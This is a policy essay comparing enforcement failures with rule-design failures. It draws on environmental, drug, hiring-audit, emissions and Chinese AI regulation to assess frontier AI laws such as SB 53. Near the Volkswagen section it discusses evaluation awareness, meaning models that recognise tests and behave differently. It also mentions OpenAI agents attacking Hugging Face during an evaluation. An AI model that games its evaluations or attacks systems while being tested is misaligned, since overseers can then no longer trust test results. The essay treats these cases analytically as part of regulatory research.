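The political philosopher David Estlund argued in *Human Nature and the Limits (If Any) of Political Philosophy* (2011) that unwillingness does not refute a requirement, even if nobody will ever meet it. In his account, people are able to do something if they would tend to succeed when they tried and did not give up. A man who dumps his rubbish by the roadside may say he is too selfish to dispose of it properly, but he would succeed if he tried, so he is able to do it and still ought to. Estlund then imagines a queue of people who all offer the same excuse. The excuse fails for each of them, even if the queue contains the whole human race.

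By this standard, a frontier developer can almost always wait for a test result. It may lose customers by waiting, but that doesn't make it unable to wait, and several developers did pause work in 2026. The two things a developer can't do are make its rivals wait and run a reliable test that nobody has invented.

*Political Feasibility* (2012), by Pablo Gilabert and Holly Lawford-Smith, separates hard constraints from soft ones. Hard constraints, such as logic and the laws of nature, rule an outcome out. Soft constraints, which are economic, institutional or cultural, make an outcome less likely but not impossible, and people can often loosen them over time. Competition between developers and a shortage of evaluators are soft constraints. The lack of a good test for loss of control is harder to classify. Researchers may eventually develop one, but for a law that takes effect next year, the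 lack of a test works much like a hard constraint.

A legislature can still take unwillingness into account, because it is choosing a rule and has to deal with how people respond, while Estlund is asking what people ought to do. He accepts this difference, saying that a society may be required to build good institutions and comply with them, but if its members won't comply, it doesn't follow that they should build the institutions anyway.

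Suppose a strict rule would prevent 100 units of harm if every company obeyed it, and a modest rule would prevent 60. If 30% of companies obey the strict rule and 90% the modest one, and harm falls in proportion to compliance, the strict rule prevents 30 units and the modest rule 54. Companies that break the strict rule are still in the wrong, but the modest rule prevents more harm. Coglianese (2023) argues in *Step Aside Chester Bowles* that, in regulation generally, the rule that is easier to comply with may be the better choice even if it offers smaller net benefits in theory.

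A third option might be a strict rule with better monitoring. If 80% of companies obeyed it, it would prevent 80 units of harm, more than either of the other options. Expected noncompliance is therefore a reason to re-examine how a rule works before relaxing its requirements.

### Giles's case for blaming the rule

In *Next Generation Compliance*, Giles (2022) argues that a rule's structure affects compliance far more than enforcement does. She headed enforcement at the EPA, the US environmental regulator, from 2009 to 2017. Officials there usually assumed that most companies complied and that enforcers would deal with the rest. The agency's cost-benefit guidance encouraged rule writers to assume 100% compliance. In the example above, that assumption would have led them to pick the strict rule and prevent 30 units of harm instead of 54.

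Her main evidence is a pair of air pollution programmes that both covered coal-fired power plants. The Acid Rain Program, which the EPA set up in 1995, worked as follows:

1. The government capped the total sulphur dioxide that the plants could emit and issued one tradable allowance for each ton.
2. Each plant measured its emissions continuously and reported them electronically every quarter. Software flagged gaps and inconsistencies.
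3. If a monitor failed, the company had to report an assumed figure that was probably well above its real emissions. It then had to buy more allowances, so a broken monitor cost it money.
4. At the end of the year, the company needed an allowance for every ton. If it fell short, it paid an automatic penalty that was higher than the price of the missing allowances.

The companies reported compliance of over 99%, with very little enforcement.

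The other programme, New Source Review, dates from 1977. Congress had exempted existing plants from the strict standards for new ones, but a company that "modified" an old plant needed a permit and modern pollution controls. Routine maintenance didn't count as modification. The company decided for itself whether a project was routine maintenance, and it didn't have to tell the government or keep records of the change. The controls were very expensive. In settlements Giles lists, individual power companies spent between $400 million and $4.6 billion to comply.

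Many companies rebuilt large parts of their plants and called the work maintenance. Giles says that over 70% of the largest coal-fired companies were in "serious and continuing violation". According to her notes, that figure comes from lawsuits against 18 of the 25 largest companies, or 72%. The EPA sued 16 of them, and the Sierra Club, an environmental group, sued two others.

The two percentages measure different things, so they don't show that compliance fell from 99% under one rule to 28% under the other. The 99% refers to whether companies held enough allowances, while the 72% is the share of large companies that were sued at some point over many years. A lawsuit is an allegation, although many of these ended in costly settlements. The 72% also doesn't measure how many of a company's plants broke the rule.

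Even so, the same companies obeyed one rule and broke the other, so a lawless corporate culture can't be the whole explanation. McCabe, in *Environmental Regulation in the U.S.*, agrees that inadequate design was a basic cause of the disputes over New Source Review. She worked on some of the cases Giles describes, but she also helped lead the EPA's enforcement office, so she is not fully independent.

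### What else differed between the two programmes

The two programs differed in cost as well as design, which probably explains some of the gap in compliance. A company could comply with the Acid Rain Program by buying allowances or burning low-sulphur coal, which became cheaper after the government deregulated the railways. Under New Source Review, it often had to install equipment costing hundreds of millions of dollars. In *What Are Water Utilities & States Doing with Compliance Data?*, Mehan, a former head of the EPA's water office, thinks Giles gives the market too little credit and that trading and strict monitoring worked together.

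The two rules also had different enforcement histories. The EPA did little enforcement of any kind for much of the 1980s, and power companies largely ignored New Source Review. The agency didn't begin its main wave of lawsuits until November 1999, so companies had years to learn that breaking the rule was safe. That would have encouraged violations even if the rule had been well written.

Like the Acid Rain Program, California's Regional Clean Air Incentives Market used tradable allowances, continuous monitors and high assumed figures for missing data. But the regulated plants varied more, the equipment malfunctioned early on, and the state had no automatic penalties. Officials ended up auditing every facility every year. A legislature that copied most of the Acid Rain Program might get the same result.

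Giles cites other successes. Congress ordered every public sewage plant to install a second stage of treatment, and a little over 20 years later 99% of 16,024 plants had done so. After people died from mistaking the weedkiller paraquat for a drink, the EPA required a container that connects only to spraying equipment, so that nobody can pour it into a bottle. Rules like these are simple enough that a violation is either obvious or physically difficult.

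Giles's evidence that violations are common is strong for the programmes that have data. In the early 2000s the EPA inspected random samples in three industries, checking each industry against one set of rules. It found noncompliance rates of 34% among makers of organic chemicals, 49% among makers of ethylene oxide and 61% among cities with combined sewers. These figures include minor violations. Few similar figures exist, and *Building Better Compliance* notes that nobody routinely collects such data on corporations in general. Giles gives one reason in *The Real World is Messy*, which is that random inspections take time that inspectors could have spent on suspected violators.

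### Does the evidence favour design over enforcement?

Jay Shimshack, a professor of public policy and economics, accepts that noncompliance is widespread but doubts that anyone has shown how to fix it through rule design. In The Regulatory Review's *Next Generation Compliance and Evidence-Based Policy*, he points out that many studies, including randomised trials, find that inspections and fines improve environmental performance, both at the companies that receive them and at other facilities in the same jurisdiction. Far fewer studies examine the effects of rule design, disclosure and outside verification. Studies of tax compliance suggest that disclosure can even backfire, because people who learn that others are cheating may cheat more.

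Giles's argument has a serious gap. She chose eight programmes, four good and four bad, and explained each result after it had happened. Her explanations are detailed and mostly persuasive, but they can't show how much compliance would rise if a legislature changed one feature of a rule.

Her critics also disagree about what more money would do. Glicksman, in *Fixing What's Wrong with Environmental Enforcement*, says larger enforcement budgets do not seem to have reduced noncompliance. Rena Steinzor, in The Regulatory Review's *Blind Spots in Environmental Enforcement*, replies in effect that the EPA has not had a larger budget in years. Its enforcement funding fell for more than a decade, and by the end of the first Trump administration the enforcement office had lost 950 positions, or 30% of its staff. She thinks unsteady enforcement teaches companies that ignoring expensive rules is worth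 the risk. If she is right, we can learn little from recent American experience about what a large and steady budget could achieve.

Giles answered in The Regulatory Review's *The Promise of Next Generation Compliance* that enforcement is essential but depends on which politicians are in power, so a rule should work even when they neglect enforcement. She added that regulators would be overmatched even with many times their current resources. She writes that a badly designed rule will produce violations that "no amount of enforcement will ever fix", but her own account of New Source Review doesn't quite support this. The EPA eventually got modern controls on many of the plants by suing one company after another, though it took about two decades and a vast amount of work.

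Giles thinks such a campaign is possible only when the violators are few and the benefits enormous. Frontier AI may meet both conditions. American environmental agencies regulate millions of entities, as Coglianese notes, while perhaps a dozen companies publish frontier safety frameworks. An office with one lawyer and one technical specialist for each company would need 24 people. A main reason to doubt enforcement in environmental law, the number of regulated companies, therefore does not apply to frontier AI.

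Her other reasons do apply to AI. A developer deciding whether its own framework requires a test is in much the same position as a company that decides in private whether a rule covers its project, under a standard that experts can argue about for years. And a regulator can't spend 20 years on a model that its developer will replace within months.

### The same dispute over treaties

Scholars of international law have had a similar debate about why states break treaties. In *On Compliance* (1993), Abram Chayes and Antonia Handler Chayes argued that states usually intend to keep the treaties they sign. They fail mainly because the treaty is ambiguous, they lack the money or skill to carry it out, or the necessary changes take time. Chayes and Chayes argued that sanctions are costly and do little about these problems, and that clearer obligations, open reporting, technical help and ways of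 settling disputes work better. This view is called the managerial school.

George Downs, David Rocke and Peter Barsoom replied in *Is the Good News about Compliance Good News about Cooperation?* (1996), the best-known statement of the enforcement school. They accepted that compliance with treaties was high but argued that this may be because states mostly sign treaties that ask for little. They measured a treaty's depth by how far it moves states from what they would have done without it. A shallow treaty gives states little reason to cheat, so it needs little enforcement. As a treaty gets deeper, the gain from cheating usually rises, so the penalty has to rise too. High compliance with shallow treaties therefore doesn't show that a deep one would work without sanctions.

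AI developers most reliably comply with the duty to publish a safety framework, which the major ones were already doing before SB 53. By the same argument, their high compliance with that duty is weak evidence of how they would respond to a release gate, which could burden them far more.

The managerial school explains other parts of the record better, such as Anthropic's misconfigured tests, which seem to reflect a lack of capacity. Ambiguity is harder to judge. Chayes and Chayes treat it largely as an honest difficulty of drafting that parties can resolve by talking. Under SB 53, the developer writes the wording, interprets it and benefits from a loose reading. Ambiguous wording may still be an honest mistake, but the developer has less reason than a regulator to be precise.

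The Acid Rain Program suggests that a rule can satisfy both schools. The obligation was clear and the data were public, as the managerial school recommends, and the automatic penalty made cheating more expensive than complying, as the enforcement school requires. It is less certain how much the rule changed what power companies did, because some would probably have switched to the cheaper low-sulphur coal anyway.

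### Six questions for telling the two apart

Noncompliance is an enforcement failure if realistic enforcement would correct it, and a design problem if it would not. Nobody can directly observe what more enforcement would have done, so an analyst needs indirect evidence. The table restates the arguments above as questions.

| Question | Suggests an enforcement failure | Suggests a design problem |
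|---|---|---|
| **Is noncompliance widespread?** | A few companies break the rule while similar ones obey it | Most companies break it, including some that obey other rules |
| **Was it foreseeable from the incentives?** | The rule made violations unprofitable, provided someone enforced it | Violations paid, and nothing in the rule offset the gain |
| **Were companies able to comply?** | Yes, by known methods | No, because the method did not exist or the company lacked the means |
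| **Could the regulator see the violation?** | Yes, from records it received or could demand | No, or only after a long investigation |
| **Would a realistic budget fix it?** | Yes, soon enough to matter | No |
| **Would full compliance achieve the aim?** | Yes | No, so even a perfect record would leave the problem unsolved |

The answer to the budget question determines whether noncompliance points to the rule itself, because that question restates the definition. The four questions above it provide evidence for the answer. The last question is separate because companies can fully comply with a rule even if the actions it requires do little good.

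Each question can also mislead. Violations may be widespread just because nobody has tried to stop them, as with New Source Review in the 1980s. Incentives can make almost any violation look foreseeable afterwards. Coglianese observes that regulation exists to change behaviour that companies would otherwise prefer, so every rule worth having gives them some reason to violate it. The useful evidence is whether the rule contained anything to counter that reason, and whether anyone pointed out the gap before the law took effect.

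Compliance can also be a poor guide to a rule's results. The federal rule on lead in drinking water has a dismal record, and an EPA review cited by Giles found that states had reported only 8% of the health-based violations to the agency. Yet according to a 2016 EPA paper cited by Mehan, the number of large water utilities with high lead readings had fallen by over 90%. The rule's loose sampling requirements may have exaggerated that drop, but they probably don't explain all of it. Conversely, power plants complied with the Acid Rain Program in 2001 while emitting 10.6 million tons of sulphur dioxide, well above the program's cap of 8.95 million, because they could use allowances saved from earlier years.

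Violations of New Source Review were widespread, foreseeable and hard to detect, which suggests a design problem. But companies could have complied, since equipment that removed 95% of the sulphur dioxide was already available, and full compliance would have cut pollution a great deal. Whether the rule itself was at fault then depends on whether 20 years of lawsuits counts as a realistic fix. That was probably too slow for people breathing the air in the meantime, so Giles's diagnosis is right, though less clearly than her figures suggest.

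### The missing risk tiers

The Midas Project alleges that OpenAI left its promised risk tiers out of three system cards. The allegation is a useful test of the questions because it isn't clearly an enforcement failure or a design problem.

| Question | Answer for the missing tiers | What it suggests |
|---|---|---|
| **Is noncompliance widespread?** | Critics have accused one developer, over three releases in a row; others made vaguer promises | Unclear |
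| **Was it foreseeable?** | Yes, because the developer writes the framework and interprets it | Design |
| **Was OpenAI able to comply?** | It could publish a tier easily, but no reliable test for loss of control exists | Enforcement for publishing, design for assessing |
| **Could the regulator see it?** | Anyone can see the omission, but not whether OpenAI assigned a tier internally | Both |
| **Would a realistic budget fix it?** | Probably, as far as the omission goes | Enforcement |
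| **Would full compliance achieve the aim?** | Only in part, because a published tier doesn't show that the test behind it was sound | Design |

The omission should be easy to correct, since adding a tier to a system card takes a paragraph and need not delay a release. Even SB 53's small fine could therefore exceed the cost of complying. The Attorney General would need one investigation and perhaps one court ruling on what "details of these assessments" means, which every other developer would read. Under New Source Review, by contrast, complying could cost a company a billion dollars.

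If the state wins, OpenAI could end the violation by publishing the tiers or by revising the framework to remove them. Only publishing them would tell the public how dangerous the company thinks its model is. A regulator could not stop the company from removing them, however many staff it had, as long as the rest of the framework met the statute's general requirements. The missing tiers are therefore probably an enforcement failure, but the developer's freedom to withdraw the promise is a problem with the rule's design.

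OpenAI's ability to comply also depends on whether it has reached a conclusion. If it has, it can publish that conclusion, and unwillingness is no defence. But if it has reached no conclusion about loss of control because the available tests don't support one, a fine would only encourage it to invent a tier. The most honest way to comply might then be to say that the model's tier is unknown and explain why, though SB 53 does not clearly require this either.

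All of this assumes that OpenAI broke the law. If its interpretation of the law is correct, there was no violation, and readers still don't know what it concluded about a major risk. That would make the design problem worse, because the company could comply fully while withholding the most useful part of its assessment.

The legislature may also have accepted this weakness deliberately, since a stricter bill might not have become law. Giles says that when rules are intended to give companies a way out, noncompliance is "a feature, not a bug". That seems too harsh for SB 53, but a legislature that knowingly traded precision for flexibility should expect some loose readings.

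### When "bad design" becomes an excuse

People who want to weaken a rule can make the same criticisms of it as people who want to improve it. Critics of New Source Review agreed with much of what Giles later wrote about it. Cato Institute's *New Source Review* blamed Congress for never defining which modifications would bring an old plant under the rule, which left the EPA to decide case by case. A Federalist Society paper argued that a standard applied this way gave companies no notice of what it prohibited. Heritage Foundation's *Why the New Source Review Program Needs Reform* said the rule discouraged companies from upgrading their plants.

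These criticisms had some force, because a company that would trigger expensive controls by improving an old plant has a reason to leave it alone. But the George W. Bush administration tried to clarify the rule partly by creating a "safe harbour" for plant renovations, which a court struck down as inconsistent with the Clean Air Act. The administration was also revising the rule while the EPA had lawsuits pending against power companies. According to GAO, the audit office of Congress, the EPA's own assessments showed that some of the revisions could affect those lawsuits, and the agency made changes to the revisions before issuing them.

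Violations of a rule can also disappear without anyone behaving better. Under an older EPA rule on bacteria in drinking water, a large water system broke the law if more than 5% of its monthly samples tested positive. Some systems took extra samples to bring the percentage down, and a study in Massachusetts estimated that this hid almost a third of violations. The EPA then changed the rule so that exceeding 5% only required a system to assess itself. By 2017 states were reporting almost no violations of the requirement, so a legislature that judged the new rule by its compliance rate would have considered it a success.

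A good redesign makes the required conduct easier to check rather than merely requiring less of it. To end the dispute over the risk tiers, a legislature could require every system card to state the developer's conclusion on each major risk, or it could stop expecting developers to publish such conclusions. Either change would remove the ambiguity, but only the first would serve SB 53's purpose of telling the public about the risks.

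Nobody can show that a rule is unenforceable until someone has made a serious attempt to enforce it, and by November 2026 no court or regulator appeared to have found a violation of SB 53. If a legislature repealed a duty simply because developers had ignored it, it would be treating unwillingness as inability, and developers could get rid of any other duty the same way. A developer that wants a rule relaxed because it can't comply should have to show what it tried and why that failed.

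The opposite mistake is to keep demanding tougher enforcement of a rule that can't work. If a law required developers to prove that a model would never escape human control, inspectors could fine every company every year without making any model safer.

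## What happened to similar mandates elsewhere?

Governments have long required companies to test, audit or report on other products before or after selling them. Compliance ranges from almost complete to very low. The five cases below differ in whether a company that ignores the mandate can still sell its product.

| Case | Duty | Can a firm reach the market without complying? | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
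| **Hiring software in New York City** | Yearly bias audit with published results | Not lawfully, but nobody checks beforehand | Few published audits, and no way to tell how many were due |
| **US clinical trial results** | Report results within a year | Yes | Many results late or missing |
| **US drug approval** | Show that a drug is safe and effective before selling it | No | High compliance before approval, delays in some trials owed afterwards |
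| **European car emissions** | Pass an emissions test before sale | No | Cars passed the test but exceeded the limit on the road |
| **Generative AI in China** | Security assessment and filing before public launch | Not lawfully | Hundreds of filed services, tested mainly for what they say |

### New York City's hiring audits

Since July 2023, New York City's Local Law 144 has required employers that use certain automated hiring tools to commission an independent audit every year, publish a summary and notify applicants. The audit compares how often the tool selects people of different sexes and ethnic groups. If a tool selects 50% of men and 35% of women, the "impact ratio" for women is 0.7. Under a rule of thumb in American discrimination law, a ratio below 0.8 is a warning sign. Local Law 144 sets no minimum, so an employer can publish a ratio of 0.7 and keep using the tool.

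*Null Compliance* (2024) examined how many employers had complied about four months after the law took effect. It used a random sample of 391 employers, drawn from a list of leading internship providers and employers that had recently hired Cornell University graduates. 155 students searched for each employer's audit reports and notices to applicants for up to 30 minutes, as a determined job applicant might. The study found audit reports from 18 employers and notices from 13.

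The sample consists mostly of employers that hire graduates for professional jobs, so it provides little evidence about shops or warehouses. The researchers also added employers they already knew had published an audit, which probably raised the rate. On the other hand, the students did not apply for jobs, so they would have missed any notice an employer sent only to applicants.

A missing report doesn't prove a violation, because the law covers a tool only if the employer relies on its output alone, gives that output more weight than any other factor, or uses it to overrule other conclusions. Two employers using the same software can therefore have different duties. SHRM, an association for human resources staff, reports that the city changed the law's scope late in drafting, after earlier versions had covered most such tools.

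Each employer decides whether the law covers its own tool and does not have to disclose that decision. The researchers call the result "null compliance", meaning that outsiders can't tell whether an employer without a report has broken the law. Of the 26 employers that answered a follow-up survey, 23 said the law did not apply to them. One employer said it had stopped using such tools for New York jobs to comply, but an outsider could not distinguish this from ignoring the law.

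Employers also have a reason not to publish. A poor ratio could help someone sue them for discrimination, and the damages could be much larger than the city's fine of up to $1,500 a day. In a related study, auditors said some clients had paid for an audit and then kept it private. Only nine of the 386 ratios in the published reports were below 0.8, although auditors said many tools on the market fail that threshold. Employers may be hiding bad results, or those with better tools may have been more willing to be audited.

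Publication remained rare. Gerchick (2025) and colleagues could find only 44 public audit reports as of early November 2024.

The city also enforced the law poorly. DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) summarises the State Comptroller's December 2025 audit of that enforcement. When auditors called the city's hotline about hiring tools, 75% of their calls never reached the department responsible. The department had reviewed 32 companies' published audits and found one problem, while the state's auditors found at least 17 potential problems in the same documents. The department has agreed to most of the Comptroller's recommendations.

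Better enforcement would catch defective audits like these, but it would do less about missing ones. Local Law 144 as written is close to a pre-deployment evaluation mandate, because it bars employers from using a covered tool without a recent audit, but in practice each employer decides whether its tool is covered. To prove that an employer needed an audit, an inspector would have to find out how much weight its managers gave to the tool's score.

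This is harder for frontier developers to do because the main AI laws define their scope by computing power and revenue, and because there are few developers to watch. The closest parallel is a developer deciding for itself whether a new model needs a full report, as OpenAI did when it released GPT-4.1 without a system card.

### Reporting the results of clinical trials

A 2007 US law requires the sponsors of many clinical trials to post the results on a public website, ClinicalTrials.gov, within a year of collecting the main data. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medicines, enforces the law. Doctors need the results of failed trials as well as successful ones, but a company gains little from publishing a failure.

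For ten years it was unclear which trials the law covered. New regulations mostly settled this in 2017, and the first trials under them were due to report in January 2018. The case therefore shows what happens when a government makes a duty clear but does little to enforce it.

*Compliance With Legal Requirement To Report Clinical Trial Results On ClinicalTrials.gov* (DeVito, Bacon and Goldacre, 2020) used the website's data to check every trial it could identify as legally due to report results. Of the 4,209 trials due by September 2019, sponsors had reported 40.9% on time and 63.8% in total, on time or late, which left 1,523 with no results. The share reported on time had stopped rising in July 2018.

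After adjusting for other factors, the most experienced sponsors, those with the most registered trials, had about 12 times the odds of reporting on time that the smallest sponsors had. Companies reported on time more often than universities and other non-commercial sponsors. Trials sponsored by the US government had the lowest on-time rate, at 31.4%.

DeVito and colleagues estimated that strict enforcement would have produced more than $4 billion in fines by September 2019, but they could not find any that the FDA had imposed. According to Greenberg Traurig's *FDA Sends Notices to More Than 2,200 Sponsors Regarding Unpublished Clinical Trial*, the maximum fine has since risen to $15,107 a day, or about $5.5 million for a trial that is a year late. TechTarget's *FDA reminds sponsors, researchers to report clinical trial results* reports that the FDA had still not collected any fines as of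 April 2026.

The FDA's limited enforcement was partly a choice. An FDA official told DeVito and colleagues in 2018 that the agency wanted voluntary compliance without legal action. According to Citeline's *Clinical Trial Reporting*, the FDA later refused a petition from campaigners to impose fines, citing its discretion, but agreed to publish its preliminary warnings. *Results May Vary, But Reporting Shouldn't* (Wicks and Clissold, 2026) counts 232 of these warnings since 2013 and eight formal notices since 2021.

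The formal notices seem to work. Acceleron Pharma received the first one in 2021 and added its missing results to the website only after the FDA threatened a fine. Ocugen received a notice in 2022 and posted its results within the 30-day deadline. Two companies are not much evidence, but they suggest a credible threat can be enough when the duty is clear and easy to meet.

In March 2026 the FDA tried a gentler approach on a larger scale, sending reminders to more than 2,200 companies and researchers. FDA (2026) reported that 29.6% of the studies highly likely to be covered had no results on the website. The 2019 figure was 36%, but the two figures come from different methods, and sponsors of older trials have had longer to post results. The FDA still sends a few individual warnings, including letters to Duchesnay and Addex in October (Russo, 2026, *FDA issues noncompliance letters to 2 biotechs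 over lack of trial data*).

The FDA's commissioner, Marty Makary, said companies were suppressing unfavourable results "far too often". Wicks and Clissold, lawyers in this field, think most failures come from missed deadlines, staff turnover and confusion over who is responsible. The better record of large sponsors supports the lawyers' explanation. But a sponsor that expected to pay $15,107 a day would probably take more care to make someone responsible, so enforcement could help whichever explanation is right.

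Universities that don't report clinical trial results can also lose grants from the National Institutes of Health (NIH), which funds much of their research. A government audit in 2022 found that NIH had not ensured that all the trials it funded complied. NIH has since sent more than 300 letters about potential noncompliance, according to *Evaluating the current landscape of clinical trials registration and results reporting policies*.

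The requirement to report clinical trial results resembles California's requirement that AI developers publish a report with each new model. In both cases, a firm can sell its product while the regulator decides whether to act. But thousands of sponsors run trials, and few people notice a missing result. Journalists and rivals read the system card of every major AI model, so they would notice within hours if a developer published nothing.

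### Drug approval

The FDA gets far better compliance with a much more expensive duty. A company may not sell a new drug in the United States until the agency has approved it, which normally requires years of trials, and companies almost always wait. The FDA estimated in 2006 that several thousand drugs were on sale without the required approval, but many of these were old products that predated the modern rules.

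A company that skipped the trials would gain little, because pharmacies, hospitals and insurers expect an approved product. Rivals also have to wait, so a company that runs its trials, unlike a developer in the race model, doesn't risk losing the market to one that skips them.

American drug law once had a review deadline of the kind that some people now propose for AI. Under a 1938 law, a company could sell a new drug 60 days after applying unless the FDA objected or extended the review. In 1960 a company applied to sell thalidomide, a sedative that caused severe birth defects. Frances Kelsey, the FDA reviewer, kept it off the market by repeatedly asking for more data. Each time, the company had to resubmit its application, which restarted the 60 days. In 1962 Congress replaced this system with one in which a drug can't be sold until the FDA approves it.

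Requiring active approval can cause long delays if the agency has too few reviewers. By the late 1980s, the FDA often took more than two years to approve a new drug. In 1992 Congress allowed it to charge companies user fees and spend the money on reviewers. In return, the FDA accepted targets for how quickly it would act. Review times fell sharply in the following years. The FDA now aims to decide 90% of standard applications within ten months and 90% of priority applications within six. For wholly new drugs, these periods begin after a 60-day initial check. If the FDA misses a target, the company still has to wait for a decision.

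The fee for a new drug application with clinical data is now more than $4 million. IFP estimates that a fully equipped evaluation centre would cost $84 million. If the developers of 30 frontier models a year split that equally, they would pay $2.8 million per model. Money would therefore not be the main obstacle to copying this arrangement, though finding qualified staff might be.

Review deadlines may reduce drug safety. The political scientist Daniel Carpenter and two colleagues reported in 2008 that drugs approved just before a deadline went on to have more safety problems than drugs approved at other times. FDA staff disputed their data and found no clear effect. Fees also make the FDA partly dependent on the industry it regulates, although companies pay whether or not the agency approves their drug.

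### What happens after accelerated approval

Compliance is weaker when evidence is due after a company has started selling. Since 1992, the FDA has been able to grant a drug for a serious disease "accelerated approval" based on early evidence, such as a shrinking tumour, that it will probably help patients. The company must then run a confirmatory trial to show that the drug does help them.

Before a drug is approved, the company loses sales if its trials are delayed. After approval, the company is already earning money from the drug, and a failed trial could end those sales. Patients also have less reason to join a trial if their doctor can prescribe the drug, since they might not receive it in the trial. So the company may be slow for reasons it can't fully control as well as for commercial ones.

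In September 2022 the inspector general of the US health department reported that 104 of 278 accelerated drug approvals still had incomplete confirmatory trials. For 35 of the 104, about a third, at least one trial had passed its original completion date.

Taking a drug off the market could also be slow. In 2011 the FDA gave accelerated approval to Makena, a drug meant to prevent premature birth. A large trial published in 2019 found no benefit, but its manufacturer contested withdrawal and the drug stayed on sale until 2023.

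In December 2022, Congress allowed the FDA to require that a confirmatory trial be under way before it grants accelerated approval. Congress also required companies to report their progress about every six months and gave the FDA a faster procedure for withdrawing approval. The first change matters most because it lets the FDA enforce part of the duty while the company still wants approval. It is too early to know how much difference the reform has made, since many confirmatory trials take years.

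Drug companies don't generally abandon their duties once a drug is on sale. RAPS's *Study*, a July 2026 article by a professional society for regulatory staff, reports that nearly nine in ten drugs with follow-up studies assigned at approval had completed them. That figure covers many kinds of study, not just confirmatory trials, and doesn't show how many were on time. Still, it shows that companies can keep meeting a requirement after the FDA has approved the drug, perhaps because they expect to need the agency's approval for their next product.

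Drug approval has two large advantages over AI evaluation. Regulators have an accepted method, the randomised trial, for finding out whether a drug works, but nobody has an equivalent for assessing the risk of losing control of an AI model. A drug also stays the same for decades, and patents protect its maker from direct copies for years. A frontier model may be out of date within months, so a ten-month review would take up most of its commercial life.

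American drug regulation addresses the dangers of testing itself, which most AI proposals overlook. A company must notify the FDA before it first tests an experimental drug on people and then wait 30 days, during which the agency can stop the trial. A comparable rule for AI might have applied to the evaluation in which OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face.

### The cars that recognised the test

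European car makers also need approval before they can sell a model, but for years the requirement did little to limit what diesel cars emitted on the road. A manufacturer submitted a car for a laboratory test, in which the car followed a fixed pattern of speeds for about 20 minutes. Approval in one EU country was valid in all of them, so manufacturers could choose where to apply, and they paid the laboratories that did the testing.

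Clean cars were expensive to build, and the equipment that removed nitrogen oxides, a harmful pollutant in diesel exhaust, could increase fuel use or maintenance. Because the emissions test was predictable, a manufacturer could save money by reducing emissions only under test conditions. In 2014 the International Council on Clean Transportation, a research group, published road measurements from 15 modern diesel cars. On average, the cars emitted about seven times the European limit of 80 milligrams of nitrogen oxides per kilometre.

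Volkswagen went furthest in evading emissions tests. In September 2015, the US Environmental Protection Agency announced that the company's software recognised a test from signals such as the position of the steering wheel and the car's speed. The software ran the emissions controls fully during tests but weakened them on the road, where some cars emitted pollutants at up to 40 times the American limit. About 11 million cars worldwide had such software, most of them in Europe.

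Each of these cars had passed its test, so officially they all complied. European law already banned "defeat devices" that weakened emissions controls in normal use, but it allowed exceptions to protect the engine. Several manufacturers used these exceptions to justify reducing their controls in cool weather, until the EU's highest court largely rejected that interpretation. National authorities had done little to look for such devices, even though European government scientists had measured high emissions on the road years before the scandal.

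Part of the failure was therefore in enforcement, but stricter inspectors using the same laboratory test would have found the same clean results. From September 2017, the EU also required new types of car to pass a test on real roads, with portable instruments measuring the exhaust on varied trips. At first these cars could emit up to 2.1 times the laboratory limit, or 168 milligrams per kilometre, and the EU later reduced this to 1.43 times, or about 114. Roadside measurements have since found much lower emissions from diesels approved under the new rules.

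The EU also strengthened enforcement. Since September 2020, the European Commission has been able to test cars already on sale, order recalls and fine a manufacturer up to €30,000 per car.

The requirement that regulators approve cars before sale helped expose Volkswagen's emissions cheating. American regulators had spent more than a year asking the company why its diesel cars had high emissions on the road. According to the Environmental Protection Agency, Volkswagen admitted the truth only when regulators made clear that they would not approve its 2016 diesel models for sale without an adequate explanation.

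Evaluation awareness, a model's ability to recognise that it is being tested, poses a similar problem in AI. A regulator could copy the European reform by varying the tests and checking models again after release. But deception by a model is much harder to measure than nitrogen oxides. Volkswagen's engineers also deliberately wrote software that recognised tests, whereas a fine for cheating would do little about a model that learned to do so without its developer intending it.

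### China's assessment before launch

China already requires some AI companies to complete a security assessment before release. Carvao explains that rules from 2023 apply to generative AI services that could influence public opinion or mobilise people. Providers must also file their algorithms in registries managed by the Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator. In practice, the rules cover most chatbots open to the Chinese public.

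A technical standard issued in February 2024 sets out the tests in unusual detail. It lists 31 risks, including content that undermines state power, discrimination, infringement of privacy and inaccurate answers in sensitive fields such as medicine. The main tests are as follows:

1. The provider writes at least 2,000 test questions covering all 31 risks, draws at least 1,000 and checks the answers. At least 90% must be acceptable.
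2. It writes at least 500 questions that the model should refuse. The model must refuse at least 95% of those it is asked.
3. It writes at least 500 questions that the model should answer, including some on sensitive subjects such as politics and history. The model may refuse no more than 5%.
4. It checks at least 4,000 randomly chosen items of training data by hand, and at least 96% must be acceptable.

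The third test stops a provider from passing by making its model refuse everything. Most Western laws on frontier models contain no numerical standards like these, so a Chinese provider knows more clearly what it must achieve. Officials still have considerable discretion. The Financial Times reported in July 2024 that officials also questioned the models themselves. An employee of one company said that its model had failed the first time for unclear reasons and that the process had taken months.

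By the end of 2024, 302 generative AI services had completed the filing, 238 of them that year, according to China's Cyberspace Administration. These figures don't give a compliance rate, because nobody knows how many services should have filed. In June 2025 the regulator said a campaign against AI misuse had dealt with more than 3,500 offending products, including some services that had launched without filing.

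Chinese AI companies have a strong reason to file, because the authorities can suspend or block their services. The companies also depend on the government in other ways, so defying it would put more than one product at risk. They have continued to release competitive models under this system, which is some evidence against the claim that any mandatory check before release would cripple an industry. But the Chinese check mostly tests what a chatbot says, and developers can often fix a bad answer with a filter or a little more training.

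China's tests do not measure whether a model can carry out a serious cyberattack or help someone make a biological weapon. The 2024 standard advises providers to pay attention to these dangers but sets no pass mark for them. The rules also exempt research and internal use that is not open to the public, so an attack like the one on Hugging Face would fall outside the assessment. Carvao notes that China's system combines safety with political control and industrial strategy, and he warns that an American review without clear limits could gradually become a licensing system.

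### Does the threat to market access explain the results?

The two FDA cases provide the best comparison, because the same agency enforces both requirements and many of the same companies are subject to both. Running the trials needed for approval can cost hundreds of millions of dollars, while posting a result takes some staff time. Yet companies almost always run the required trials and often fail to post results, so cost alone does not determine compliance.

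The comparison is imperfect because about half the trials that DeVito and colleagues studied had non-commercial sponsors, many of which have no product to sell. The FDA has also rarely fined sponsors for missing results, and regular fines might have brought reporting much closer to the level of compliance before approval. The missing results therefore show that a duty needs active enforcement when it isn't a condition for selling a product, but not that such a condition is the only approach that can work.

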